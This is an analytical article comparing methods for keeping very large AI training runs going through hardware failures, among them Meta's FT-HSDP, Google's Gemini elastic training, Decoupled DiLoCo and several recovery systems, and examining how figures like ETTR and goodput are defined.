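1. The healthy replicas wait at the gradient exchange. After 60 seconds, three times the length of a normal step, the software treats the missing replica as failed.
2. Each surviving replica holds a vote. A lead GPU asks all the others in its replica whether they received the complete gradient sum. If they all did, the replica updates its parameters and moves on. If even one did not, the whole replica discards its gradients and repeats the step.
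3. The surviving replicas form a new group and continue training.
4. Meanwhile, the system replaces the broken machine and restarts the failed replica.
5. The repaired replica copies the current state from a healthy one and rejoins.

The vote is necessary because a GPU can fail during the exchange, after sending its gradients to some replicas but not others. Replicas may therefore vote differently, so that one goes on to step 100 while two others still have to finish step 99. FT-HSDP lets that replica continue and treats the other two as returning replicas.

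A returning replica has to catch up with a moving target. If it copies the state from the end of step 99 while the others train step 100, it is already one step behind when the copy is complete. FT-HSDP solves this with a zero gradient. Suppose replicas 0, 1 and 2 are about to train step 100, and replica 3 is returning. While the others compute their gradients, replica 3 copies their state from the end of step 99. All four then join the gradient exchange, with replica 3 contributing only zeros:

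G = g₀ + g₁ + g₂ + 0

All four replicas now have the same parameters, optimizer state and gradient sum, so the optimizer produces the same result in each. Replica 3 trains normally from step 101 on.

The healthy GPUs can send copies of their state while they continue training because that state doesn't change until the optimizer update at the end of the step. The copies pass through CPU memory and don't compete with training for the GPUs' fast network. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, at 14 bytes per parameter, each GPU in a replica of 8,192 GPUs would have to fetch about 3.4 gigabytes in roughly 20 seconds.

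Because Meta's engineers could rarely use 100,000 GPUs for testing, they emulated a run of that size on CPUs. In the emulation, agreeing on which replicas were healthy took nine seconds. The engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds before the GPU cluster was ready.

### The test on 98,000 GPUs

Salpekar and colleagues tested FT-HSDP once at full scale, with 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each in four buildings. Each replica trained a model with several trillion parameters. When nothing failed, training was as fast as it had been without FT-HSDP.

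The engineers then killed one replica. The others took about three minutes to detect the failure, drop the replica and repeat the interrupted step. The engineers had expected about half that. They traced 45 seconds to a system that prevents abrupt changes in power use and another 45 to a bug. The remaining 11 replicas continued training at full speed per GPU. When the repaired replica returned, the next step took about two minutes instead of 20 seconds.

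The measured stalls add up to about 4 minutes and 40 seconds. The paper's total of "about three minutes" is right only if the fixes for the two 45-second delays work as intended, which the team had not yet confirmed at full scale.

The paper then calculates the effective training time for one failure every 18 minutes. It assumes that repairing a replica takes 10 minutes, of which the whole run stalls for 3 and trains on 11 of its 12 replicas for the other 7. The remaining 8 minutes are normal:

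(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 14.4 / 18 = 80%

The printed formula has 11/18 in place of 11/12. This must be a misprint, because 11/18 would give 68% instead of the reported 80%. With the measured stalls, the correct formula gives 72%.

The 80% is therefore calculated from a single failure, and no long run has confirmed it. It also leaves out overlapping failures. If failures arrive at random, 18 minutes apart on average, about 43% of the 10-minute repairs would still be in progress when the next failure came.

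The stalls account for 16.7 of the 20 percentage points of remaining loss, and the missing replica for only 3.2. Detecting failures sooner would therefore help more than repairing replicas faster. Meta plans to replace the 60-second timeout with its much faster diagnostic tool.

The benefit also depends on how often failures happen. The table applies the same calculation to the three failure rates discussed earlier for 100,000 GPUs.

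| Time between failures | Basis | Full restart, 10 minutes | FT-HSDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 minutes | Meta's estimate | 44% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | Llama 3 rate | 67% | 88% |
| 50 minutes | Rate of the 32,000-GPU job | 80% | 93% |

At the lowest rate, FT-HSDP gains 13 percentage points instead of 36. That is still equivalent to about 13,000 GPUs.

### Training with a replica missing

A training step on 11 of 12 replicas uses 8% less text than a full step. Its gradient is about 4% noisier because it averages over fewer texts. The learning rate schedule normally assumes full batches, so the rate may be slightly too high for such a step.

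Salpekar and colleagues tested the effect of removing replicas during training. They used 256 GPUs to train mixture-of-experts models with 3 billion active parameters on 500 billion tokens of text, and began removing replicas after 200 billion tokens. In the harshest setting, they removed three replicas at once for 4,000 steps, twice in every 11,000 steps. They tracked the training loss and the results on separate sets of code, reasoning, mathematics and general text.

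The loss fluctuated for a while after replicas dropped out, and it fluctuated more with three missing than with one. By the end of training, the researchers could not distinguish the models that had lost replicas from those trained without interruption. They recommend multiplying the learning rate by the square root of the share of healthy replicas, which made the fluctuations smaller. With 11 of 12 replicas healthy, this lowers the learning rate by about 4%.

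These results are encouraging, but they come from a much smaller system. The full-scale run had nearly 400 times as many GPUs and a model with trillions of parameters, and it was too short to show an effect on quality. The pattern of failures would also differ. At one failure every 18 minutes, a run would lose a replica about 200 times in 11,000 steps, for around 30 steps each time, whereas the harshest test had two very long absences. The paper acknowledges that extrapolating from small experiments is questionable, but argues that almost nobody can afford to repeat a full-scale run and that laboratories already choose their training settings this way.

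### Google's experience with Gemini

Google has used a similar method in production. It trained Gemini 2.5 on several pods of 8,960 TPUs in more than one datacenter, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. After a local failure, the system continued training without the affected slice, a group of connected TPUs. *Gemini 2.5* reports that each such change delayed training by tens of seconds, compared with at least ten minutes when a run has to wait for healthy machines. While the slice recovered, training ran at about 97% of its normal speed.

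The TPUs were computing for 93.4% of the run. About half of the remaining time went into these reconfigurations and half into rare cases in which they failed. Three interruptions an hour at 40 seconds each would take up 3.3% of the run, which fits the reported share for reconfigurations. At ten minutes each, they would have taken up half of the run.

This is stronger evidence than Meta's single test because it covers a complete production run. It also shows that a good fallback matters, since the rare failed reconfigurations took up about as much time as all the successful ones. But Google has published few details of how the system works, so other laboratories can't easily copy it or check why it sometimes failed.

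Google's first Gemini models recovered from failures more simply, by loading the state directly from an intact replica's memory instead of from storage. *Gemini: A Family of Highly Capable Multimodal Models* (2023) reports that this raised the goodput of the largest job from 85% to 97%. Gemini 2.5 was trained at a larger scale, so its lower figure of 93% doesn't mean that the newer method is worse.

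### Decoupled DiLoCo

In both FT-HSDP and Google's elastic method, the replicas still exchange gradients at every step, so each failure briefly stops all of them. In April 2026, Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google proposed removing this dependence in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Their method divides a run into "learners", each with its own copy of the model, its own optimizer and its own share of the text. The learners train independently, and their parameters gradually drift apart.

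A separate program, the syncer, keeps them close together. It runs only on CPUs and maintains a shared version of the model. For each learner m, it calculates how far the learner's parameters have moved from an earlier shared version:

Δₘ = θ_shared − θₘ

The syncer averages these differences and uses the result like a gradient, updating the shared version with a second optimizer. It then sends the new parameters to the learners, which use them to replace their own. In the paper's experiments, the model is split into 24 fragments and the syncer updates one per step, so each fragment is synchronized every 24 steps while the learners continue training.

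The learners' differences point in nearly unrelated directions, so their plain average is much shorter than the differences themselves. The average of eight perpendicular vectors of equal length, for example, is only about 35% as long as each of them. For most of the model, the syncer therefore averages lengths and directions separately, so that the update doesn't shrink as learners are added.

If a learner fails, the syncer continues without it. In most of the experiments, it needs a result from only one learner, although it waits a little longer for others if there is time. It then weights each learner by the work done since the last update:

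weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

A learner that trains for 24 steps on 1 million tokens per step gets a weight of 24, counting tokens in millions. If it misses half the steps, it gets 12. If it takes all 24 steps but has only half its chips, and so processes half as many tokens per step, it gets 6.

In a test with learners of different speeds, waiting for all eight before updating gave a goodput of 84%. Updating as soon as the first learner was ready raised goodput to 100%, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. With a short extra wait after that, goodput stayed at 100% and the score rose to 37.0.

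After a long absence, a learner copies the parameters and optimizer state from a healthy peer. It may rejoin with parameters up to 24 steps out of date, which FT-HSDP would not allow.

Douillard and colleagues simulated failures on up to 2.4 million chips, assuming that each chip causes one interruption a year. At that rate, a run on 150,000 chips is interrupted every 3.5 minutes, and a run on 1.2 million every 26 seconds. Their "elastic" baseline works like Gemini 2.5's system.

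| Method | Goodput, 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data parallelism | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Elastic data parallelism | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

The assumed failure rate of one interruption per chip per year, or one per 8,766 chip-hours, is about six times Llama 3's rate of one per 51,000 GPU-hours. At Llama 3's rate, a run would need about 870,000 GPUs to have a failure every 3.5 minutes, and elastic training still reaches 88% at that frequency. For a run on 100,000 GPUs, decoupling should therefore gain much less than the 30 percentage points in the 1.2-million-chip column.

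The simulation may also overestimate the benefit of elastic training. It uses a fixed duration for every reconfiguration, whereas Gemini 2.5's training lost about 3% of its time to failed reconfigurations.

The team measured the effect on model quality by training real models on roughly a thousand chips and imposing the simulated failures on those runs. In the main test, they trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens.

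| Condition | Average text score, elastic | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Average image score, elastic | Image, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No failures | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
| 1.2 million simulated chips | 69.7 | 69.8 | 59.4 | 58.6 |

These differences are small and go in both directions. In a separate comparison without failures, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 0.8 to 2.1 points lower on image tasks at all three model sizes. But the smallest of those models, when trained on 50 times as much data, scored higher with Decoupled DiLoCo on both text and images. Using 16 learners instead of eight slightly lowered the scores of a 2-billion-parameter model, so the extra goodput in the last row of the simulation table may come with slightly lower model quality. The largest model with published scores had 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the models that would need this kind of protection.

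Decoupled DiLoCo also needs much less communication. For the 5-billion-parameter model split between two datacenters, with one-second steps, the team estimates that keeping the chips computing 90% of the time would take 1.7 gigabits per second instead of 104. In a test, eight learners spread across the United States trained a 12-billion-parameter model about as fast as eight in the same building. Ordinary data parallelism over the same connections was more than ten times slower, though it ran without the extra bandwidth that would normally be reserved for it.

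### Other ways to avoid a full restart

A run can keep its batch complete after a failure if each share of the data is assigned to several replicas. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each replica an ordered list of shares, and normally each replica computes only the first. If one replica fails, another has the missing share further down its list, so the run can still produce exactly the full gradient. But every replica then has to compute two shares per step, so losing one replica out of 600 roughly halves the training speed, while leaving the failed replica out of the exchange would shrink the batch by only 0.2%.

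SPARe makes sense only when restarts waste a very large amount of time. Its simulation assumes 600,000 GPUs, a failure every five minutes and a full restart of an hour. Under these conditions, an ordinary run with checkpoints barely progressed. With SPARe, training took 2.3 to 2.9 times as long as it would without failures, compared with 3.9 to 6.1 times for conventional replication.

Earlier systems rearranged the surviving machines. Oobleck (2023) prepares pipeline layouts for different numbers of machines and switches to a suitable one after a failure. ReCycle (2024) passes a failed machine's work to machines that hold the same layers in other replicas. Neither needs idle spares, but some machines get more work than others and can delay the rest. Salpekar and colleagues add that pipelines would be less efficient across distant buildings, and that connections would still be hard to rebuild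 with ordinary collective communication libraries.

PHOENIX, the system by Xie and colleagues, uses spare machines and extra network traffic instead. At every step, each GPU copies its part of the optimizer's state to another machine. When a machine fails, the others pause while a spare receives the missing state and joins the run. The run repeats at most one step, and the batch stays the same. Recovery took about 40 seconds on up to 512 GPUs.

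Some failures don't require new hardware. For example, a GPU may still be usable after a contained memory error crashes the training process. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) keeps the model's state in GPU memory under the control of a separate process, so the state survives a crash. A second copy of the training program waits on the same GPUs, with its connections already set up, and takes over when the first copy crashes. The software updates the model in small chunks and can finish an interrupted update without going back to a checkpoint.

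On up to 72 GPUs, Leto recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best checkpoint-based systems in the comparison. The whole job still pauses, and Leto doesn't help when a machine needs repair or replacement. It is unclear how often it would help. Restarting on the same machines resolved 22.7% of failures in ByteDance's large jobs, but 73% in a study of 256 GPUs cited by Kim and colleagues.

A more robust network can prevent some interruptions. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow et al., 2026) describes a protocol that OpenAI and Microsoft use in their largest training clusters. MRC (Multipath Reliable Connection) splits each GPU's network connection into four or eight links to separate networks and spreads every transfer over more than a hundred paths. If a packet disappears, the sender stops using that path and resends the packet on another, usually within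 tens of microseconds. It then tests the abandoned path in the background and returns to it if it works again.

Before MRC, losing the link between a GPU's network card and the first switch would end the job, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026). When a faulty optical part repeatedly interrupted four such links in a job on 50,000 GPUs, training slowed by about 25% for a minute and then recovered. During a job on 75,000 GPUs, four switches higher in the network had to be rebooted. In the one case the paper describes in detail, training slowed briefly when the switch failed, and the reboot did not affect training. The run still fails if the optical part in a GPU's network card cuts out, because all the card's links pass through it.

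MRC can't help with a broken GPU. Network faults and communication timeouts made up about 14% of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. Preventing all of them would lengthen an 18-minute interval between failures to only 21 minutes, so a job that uses MRC still needs the other methods.

### The case for stopping and restarting

The strongest practical argument for a full restart is that, after going back to a checkpoint, the run repeats the same steps on the same texts with the same number of replicas. Engineers can then compare losses down to the last bit to check a code change or look for silent corruption. If a replica was missing when a step first ran but is present when engineers repeat that step, the losses will differ even if nothing is wrong.

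Decoupled DiLoCo records which learners contributed to each update and when each received new parameters. Replaying this record gives identical results, but the replay needs the same learners at every step. If one fails, the replay has to go back to a checkpoint. For FT-HSDP, a record of which replicas took part in each step might be enough to reproduce a run exactly, but Salpekar and colleagues don't describe such a feature.

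The order of the training data changes too. Meta's researchers require the run to use every batch exactly once, so a returning replica resumes with the text it was about to process when it failed, and the model sees this text later than planned. A replica that fails unusually often could still have text left when the others have finished, though Meta has found this to be rare.

Extra copies of the model also take up memory. Each FT-HSDP replica must hold the complete optimizer state, which many other runs divide among all their replicas. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, at 16 bytes each, 12 replicas on 98,000 GPUs would need about 4 gigabytes per GPU. With 120 replicas, a failure would remove less than 1% of the run's capacity, but each GPU would need 39 gigabytes, about half of its memory, so Meta chose 10 to 20 replicas. Meta also moves some of the optimizer state to CPU memory,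 and fetching each gigabyte back takes about 60 milliseconds.

The change in batch size seems less of a concern when only one replica in 12 is missing. Teams sometimes make similar changes deliberately, as Marin did when it cut its batch by 6% because it had fewer TPUs. Decoupled DiLoCo is a bigger departure because it replaces the usual optimization method for the entire run, even when nothing has failed.

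At smaller scales, the time saved may not outweigh these drawbacks. Salpekar and colleagues themselves write that synchronous training "works fine with 32K GPUs", where Meta lost about 3–5% of GPU time to recovery. Continuing through failures could save only part of that time. OpenAI's jobs on 50,000 and 75,000 GPUs were also synchronous, so synchronous training evidently isn't limited to 32,000 GPUs. However, Araujo and colleagues mention that operators can already remove failed machines from running jobs without coordinating the whole run. They don't explain how, so OpenAI's jobs may also have used some method of continuing through failures.

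On 100,000 GPUs, whether to keep training during a repair or restart the whole run depends on how fast a full restart can become. Meta calculates that each failure under FT-HSDP loses as much computing time as stopping the whole run for about 3.6 minutes. The run stalls for 3 minutes and spends 7 minutes without one-twelfth of its GPUs. A synchronous restart that took 3.6 minutes and repeated almost no work would do equally well, and would keep every training step the same. Meta is far from restarting that fast, since setting up the connections alone took about 200 seconds. Systems that swap in a spare machine have restarted training in 20 to 40 seconds, but only on about 1,000 GPUs or fewer.

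A run that can continue through failures still has to stop for some code changes. An update to the model or the optimizer has to take effect on all replicas at the same step, or their parameters will no longer match. Fast restarts would therefore help even a run that never stopped for a hardware failure.

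## How well do these designs work, and can their results be compared?

Wan and colleagues' main result for their recovery system is an effective training time ratio (ETTR) of up to 97% over three months, in ByteDance's dense run on 9,600 GPUs. Meta and Google have published similar figures for their own runs.

| Run | GPUs or TPUs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | 16,384 | Over 90% effective training time |
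| Recurring pretraining job (Meta) | About 32,000 | 95–97% effective training time |
| Dense model (ByteDance) | 9,600 | Up to 97% ETTR |
| Mixture-of-experts model (ByteDance) | 9,600 | Lower ETTR than the dense run |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | Several pods of 8,960 | Chips computing for 93.4% of the run |
| Muse Wonder pretraining (Meta) | Not given with the result | Over 85% goodput |

ByteDance's "up to 97%" is the plateau reached by the cumulative ETTR, which covers all the time since the run began. The cumulative ETTR fell slightly late in both runs. A slight fall in a cumulative figure can hide a bad period, because 80 days at 97% followed by 10 days at 90% average 96.2%. Wan and colleagues therefore also plot the ETTR for each one-hour window, which fluctuated more towards the end. They also plot the mixture-of-experts run's ETTR, which was lower, but don't give a figure for it.

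### Time lost per interruption

A run that seldom fails can have a high ETTR even if each recovery is slow. Dividing the lost time by the number of interruptions gives a better idea of how fast a team recovers.

| Run | Time lost | Interruptions | Lost per interruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance dense | At least 3% of 90 days, or 65 hours | 175 | At least 22 minutes |
| Llama 3 405B | Less than 10% of 54 days, or 130 hours | 466 | Less than 17 minutes |
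| Meta, 32,000 GPUs | 3–5% | One every 156 minutes | 5–8 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 | 6.6% | About three an hour (assumed) | About 80 seconds |

ByteDance's run ties with Meta's 32,000-GPU job for the highest ETTR in this table, but it also lost the most time per interruption. Its interruption count may leave out failures that a simple restart resolved. Adding a typical share of those would lower the loss to about 18 minutes per interruption, which is still the highest.

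Meta's 5–8 minutes may be too low. Salpekar and colleagues describe saving every 100 steps of about 20 seconds for FT-HSDP. If the 32,000-GPU job had saved only that often, it would have repeated nearly 17 minutes of work after an average failure, more than the whole loss in the table. Either that job saved more often or had shorter steps, or its effective training time includes time spent repeating steps.

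For Muse Wonder, the loss per interruption depends on the size of the job. At 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions and 85% goodput, a job on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 28 minutes and lose about 4 minutes each time, while a job on 10,000 GPUs would stop every 4.7 hours and lose about 42 minutes. That goodput would be excellent for the larger job but poor for the smaller one.

ByteDance's 22 minutes per incident is also much longer than the times in its component tests, where every symptom except NaN values took at most 109 seconds on average to resolve. At that speed, 175 incidents would have taken up about 5 hours of the dense run instead of 65. The tests mostly measure the time from locating a fault to restarting, so the other 60 hours, most of which fast restarts can't recover, probably went into noticing failures, searching for the causes of hangs, slow first steps and restarts missing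 from the count.

### What the percentages include

Suppose a run waits 12 hours in a queue and then lasts 30 days, or 720 hours. It spends 680 hours on new training steps, 15 on restarts after hardware faults, 10 on repeating lost steps, and 15 on crashes caused by the engineers' own code.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All time since the start | 680 / 720 | 94.4% |
| Queue included | 680 / 732 | 92.9% |
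| Crashes from the engineers' code left out | 680 / 705 | 96.5% |
| The same, with repeated steps counted as training | 690 / 705 | 97.9% |

One run can therefore have an efficiency anywhere from 93% to 98%, depending on the rule used to calculate it. For Meta's research clusters, Kokolis and colleagues count queueing as lost time and try to exclude failures of the user's program. Their rule would give this run an efficiency of 680/717, or 94.8%. ByteDance's figure evidently includes such failures, because Wan and colleagues attribute part of the late decline to new long-context code. Queueing adds little time to a run with its own cluster, but it can be a large part of the total on a shared one.

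Meta also measures effective training time across its fleet. In a post on the website of PyTorch, the machine-learning library, Meta's engineers define this as the share of a job's total time spent on new data. Time spent repeating steps or starting, compiling and shutting down the program counts as waste. By the end of 2025, the figure was above 90% for offline training. One improvement shortened shutdown by about 30 minutes per job, which is 2% of a one-day job but only 0.04% of a 54-day run. Exceeding 90% on average across a fleet is therefore a different achievement from exceeding it in a single long run.

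Spare hardware can change the result much more. ServerNews reports that over 11% of the GPUs in Prometheus are either broken or waiting in reserve. If Meta's goodput covers only the 64 active GPUs in each group of 72, then 85% goodput corresponds to

85% × 64/72 = 75.6%

of the installed capacity. If Meta already counts the eight spares as lost, the active GPUs must have had a goodput of 85% ÷ (64/72) = 95.6%, about the same as the 32,000-GPU job. The published figure could mean either. For ByteDance, the choice hardly matters: five idle standbys for 1,200 machines would lower 97% to 96.6%.

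Goodput may also reflect slowdowns in training, which ETTR does not measure. According to Lee and colleagues, one faulty machine can reduce goodput just by slowing the job down. By that standard, a slow machine would lower Meta's figure but not ByteDance's.

The difference between measuring time and measuring completed work becomes more important as designs replace stops with slowdowns. According to ServerNews, Prometheus runs several copies of a model, and when one fails, the others repeat the interrupted step and continue. If one copy in 12 is missing for a day, the result can still be 100% when measured by time, but it is 92% when measured by completed work. Salpekar and colleagues calculate 80% for 100,000 GPUs based on work; counting only time would give 83%. Araujo and colleagues' network protocol has a similar effect. When faulty links slowed OpenAI's 50,000-GPU job by about 25% for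 a minute, the job lost about 15 seconds of work, but its ETTR would not have changed.

### High ETTR with low MFU

ETTR doesn't measure how much of the hardware's peak throughput a run uses. In the cluster where Amazon tested Guard, MFU was initially 5%, so even a run with a perfect ETTR would have used only a twentieth of that peak.

A team can also get more training done by accepting a lower ETTR in exchange for faster code. ByteDance's mixture-of-experts run had 125 incidents in one month, compared with about 58 a month in the dense run. If each incident also took 22 minutes, the run's ETTR would have been about 94%. But its engineers raised MFU to 1.58 times the starting value, or about 1.29 times on average if the increase was steady. On these assumptions, the run did 1.21 times as much work (0.94 × 1.29) as one that kept the original code and never stopped.

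Wan and colleagues report MFU only relative to the lowest value in each run. Without absolute values, readers can't multiply MFU by ETTR to find how much of the hardware's peak either run used, or compare the two runs' overall efficiency with that of other companies' runs.

### How ByteDance resolved its incidents

Wan and colleagues show which part of their system resolved each incident in the two runs.

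| Remedy | Dense run, three months | Mixture-of-experts run, one month |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a machine after an explicit failure | 128 (73.1%) | 71 (56.8%) |
| Hot update to change code or data | 20 (11.4%) | 31 (24.8%) |
| Over-eviction after stack-trace analysis | 15 (8.6%) | 9 (7.2%) |
| Code rollback | 12 (6.9%) | 14 (11.2%) |
| Total | 175 | 125 |

Removing a machine with a clear fault was the most common remedy in both runs. This needs good monitoring and a few spare machines, which would help any large synchronous job. Hot updates and rollbacks, the remedies that deal with changing code, together resolved 18% of incidents in the dense run and 36% in the mixture-of-experts run, where the engineers made more custom optimizations.

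The counts don't show how much time each remedy saved. For a rough estimate, suppose the engineers of the dense run had relied on the slower practices that Wan and colleagues describe:

- Each of the 128 explicit failures takes 1 minute to notice and 2 to 15 minutes to locate. Requeueing takes another 10 minutes, and with a checkpoint every half hour, the run repeats 15 minutes of work. The total is 60 to 87 hours.
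- Each of the 27 failures resolved by over-eviction or rollback takes a 30-minute timeout and 90 minutes of manual diagnosis, plus the same 25 minutes for requeueing and repeated work. The total is 65 hours.
- Each of the 20 updates takes 10 minutes, for a total of about 3 hours.

Together, these would take 128 to 156 hours, or 6–7% of the run, for an ETTR of 93–94%. At its best, ByteDance's system would then have gained three or four percentage points, or about 600,000 to 870,000 GPU-hours. That is a lot of computing time, but the gain is smaller than the five-point difference that can come from defining ETTR differently.

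The 15 over-eviction incidents make up a larger share of this estimate than of the incident count. At 145 minutes each, they would have taken 36 hours, or 1.7% of the run. This figure depends heavily on the assumed diagnosis time of 90 minutes, which comes from a single case. Some of ByteDance's searches took days, while other companies' newer tools can find the cause of a hang in minutes.

The results also barely test an important part of the system, the replay of training on small groups of machines, which is meant for silent corruption. Wan and colleagues report that the implicit failures in these two runs were hangs and slowdowns, and they list no incident resolved by replay. A high ETTR in these runs is therefore not evidence that replay works well.

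### Deployments without a control run

All the results in the first table come from the companies that built the systems. None of them made the most direct test of the benefit, which would be to train the same model for the same period on equivalent machines with older recovery methods. For ByteDance's dense run, that test would have used another 20.7 million GPU-hours. The two runs would also have had different failures, so a single comparison might not measure the benefit reliably.

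Without a control, the recovery system's effect is hard to separate from that of reliable hardware, experienced engineers and a well-tested program. Meta's 32,000-GPU job is a useful comparison because it reached 95–97% while still restarting every GPU from a checkpoint after a failure. It had more than three times as many GPUs as ByteDance's run and stopped several times as often. Meta also removed faulty servers automatically and had its own fast diagnostic tools, so it did much more than requeue a batch job. Still, its result shows that ByteDance's combination of methods isn't the only way to reach 97%.

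Tests of individual components (saving checkpoints, finding faulty machines and restarting) are better evidence of cause and effect because they compare methods directly, but their results still depend on the baseline. Wan and colleagues say in one place that a run without their monitoring would notice a fault after a timeout of about 30 minutes, and in another that the default timeout is about 10 minutes. Their checks detect a broken network card in 30 seconds, so detection is about 60 times as fast by the first figure and 20 times as fast by the second. A faster component also improves the whole run only if the run often has to wait for it.

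Before-and-after comparisons fall in between. Google's gain from restoring Gemini's state from an intact replica and Amazon's gains from Guard are real improvements in production, but other parts of a cluster usually improve over the same months and may account for some of the difference. Engineers could get a fairer comparison from a single run by choosing at random between two recovery methods after each failure. With only 15 over-evictions in three months, though, they would probably have to combine the results of several runs.

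### The argument for serving every workload

Kokolis and colleagues argue against building infrastructure for only one kind of job. More than 90% of jobs on Meta's research clusters fit on a single server, and most researchers sharing such a cluster would gain nothing from a system designed for 10,000 GPUs.

When a large, high-priority job fails and returns to the queue, the scheduler may stop smaller, lower-priority jobs to make room for it. Those jobs lose the work since their last checkpoint and have to wait for machines again. Kokolis and colleagues attribute 16% of lost goodput to this displacement. Engineers who judge a recovery system only by the large job's ETTR miss this loss, and may increase it by giving the job a higher priority so that it restarts sooner.

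Pretraining used 94.0% of the GPU time in Shanghai AI Laboratory's Kalos cluster, even though evaluation jobs were far more numerous. Cutting pretraining's GPU time by 3% would therefore free 2.8% of the cluster's total, while eliminating evaluation jobs altogether would free only 0.8%.

Displacement is also partly an argument for one specialized method, restarting a job on the machines it already holds. The job never returns to the queue, so it doesn't displace other jobs. With hot updates and a small pool of standbys, a large job on a shared cluster would need new machines from the scheduler only when the standbys ran out. The standbys would be unavailable to other users, but at ByteDance's scale they are less than 1% of the machines.

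One platform can serve both months-long pretraining runs and ordinary jobs. ByteDance's system covers hundreds of thousands of training jobs, most of which must be far smaller than its 9,600-GPU runs. Wan and colleagues report that it automatically identified 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures in three months. If these come from the same three months as their list of all incidents, the system identified 96% of the explicit failures and 98% of the implicit ones. Meta also made more than 40 changes across its fleet to reduce idle time. One of them, reusing compiled code across jobs, cut average compilation time by about 40%, which helps whenever a small job starts or a large one recovers.

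Companies outside the largest AI laboratories are adopting similar methods. InfoQ's *Netflix Treats GPU Reliability as a Distributed Systems Problem* (2026) describes a platform Netflix is building for both training and inference (running finished models). The platform combines layered health checks and automated repairs with training that tolerates hardware failures. Because it also covers inference, it is closer to the general infrastructure that Kokolis and colleagues recommend than to a system built only for pretraining.

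Smaller operators have less use for some of the other methods, such as over-eviction, but health checks and background saving help jobs of almost any size. Reflection AI relied on background saving for a job on 6,144 GPUs.
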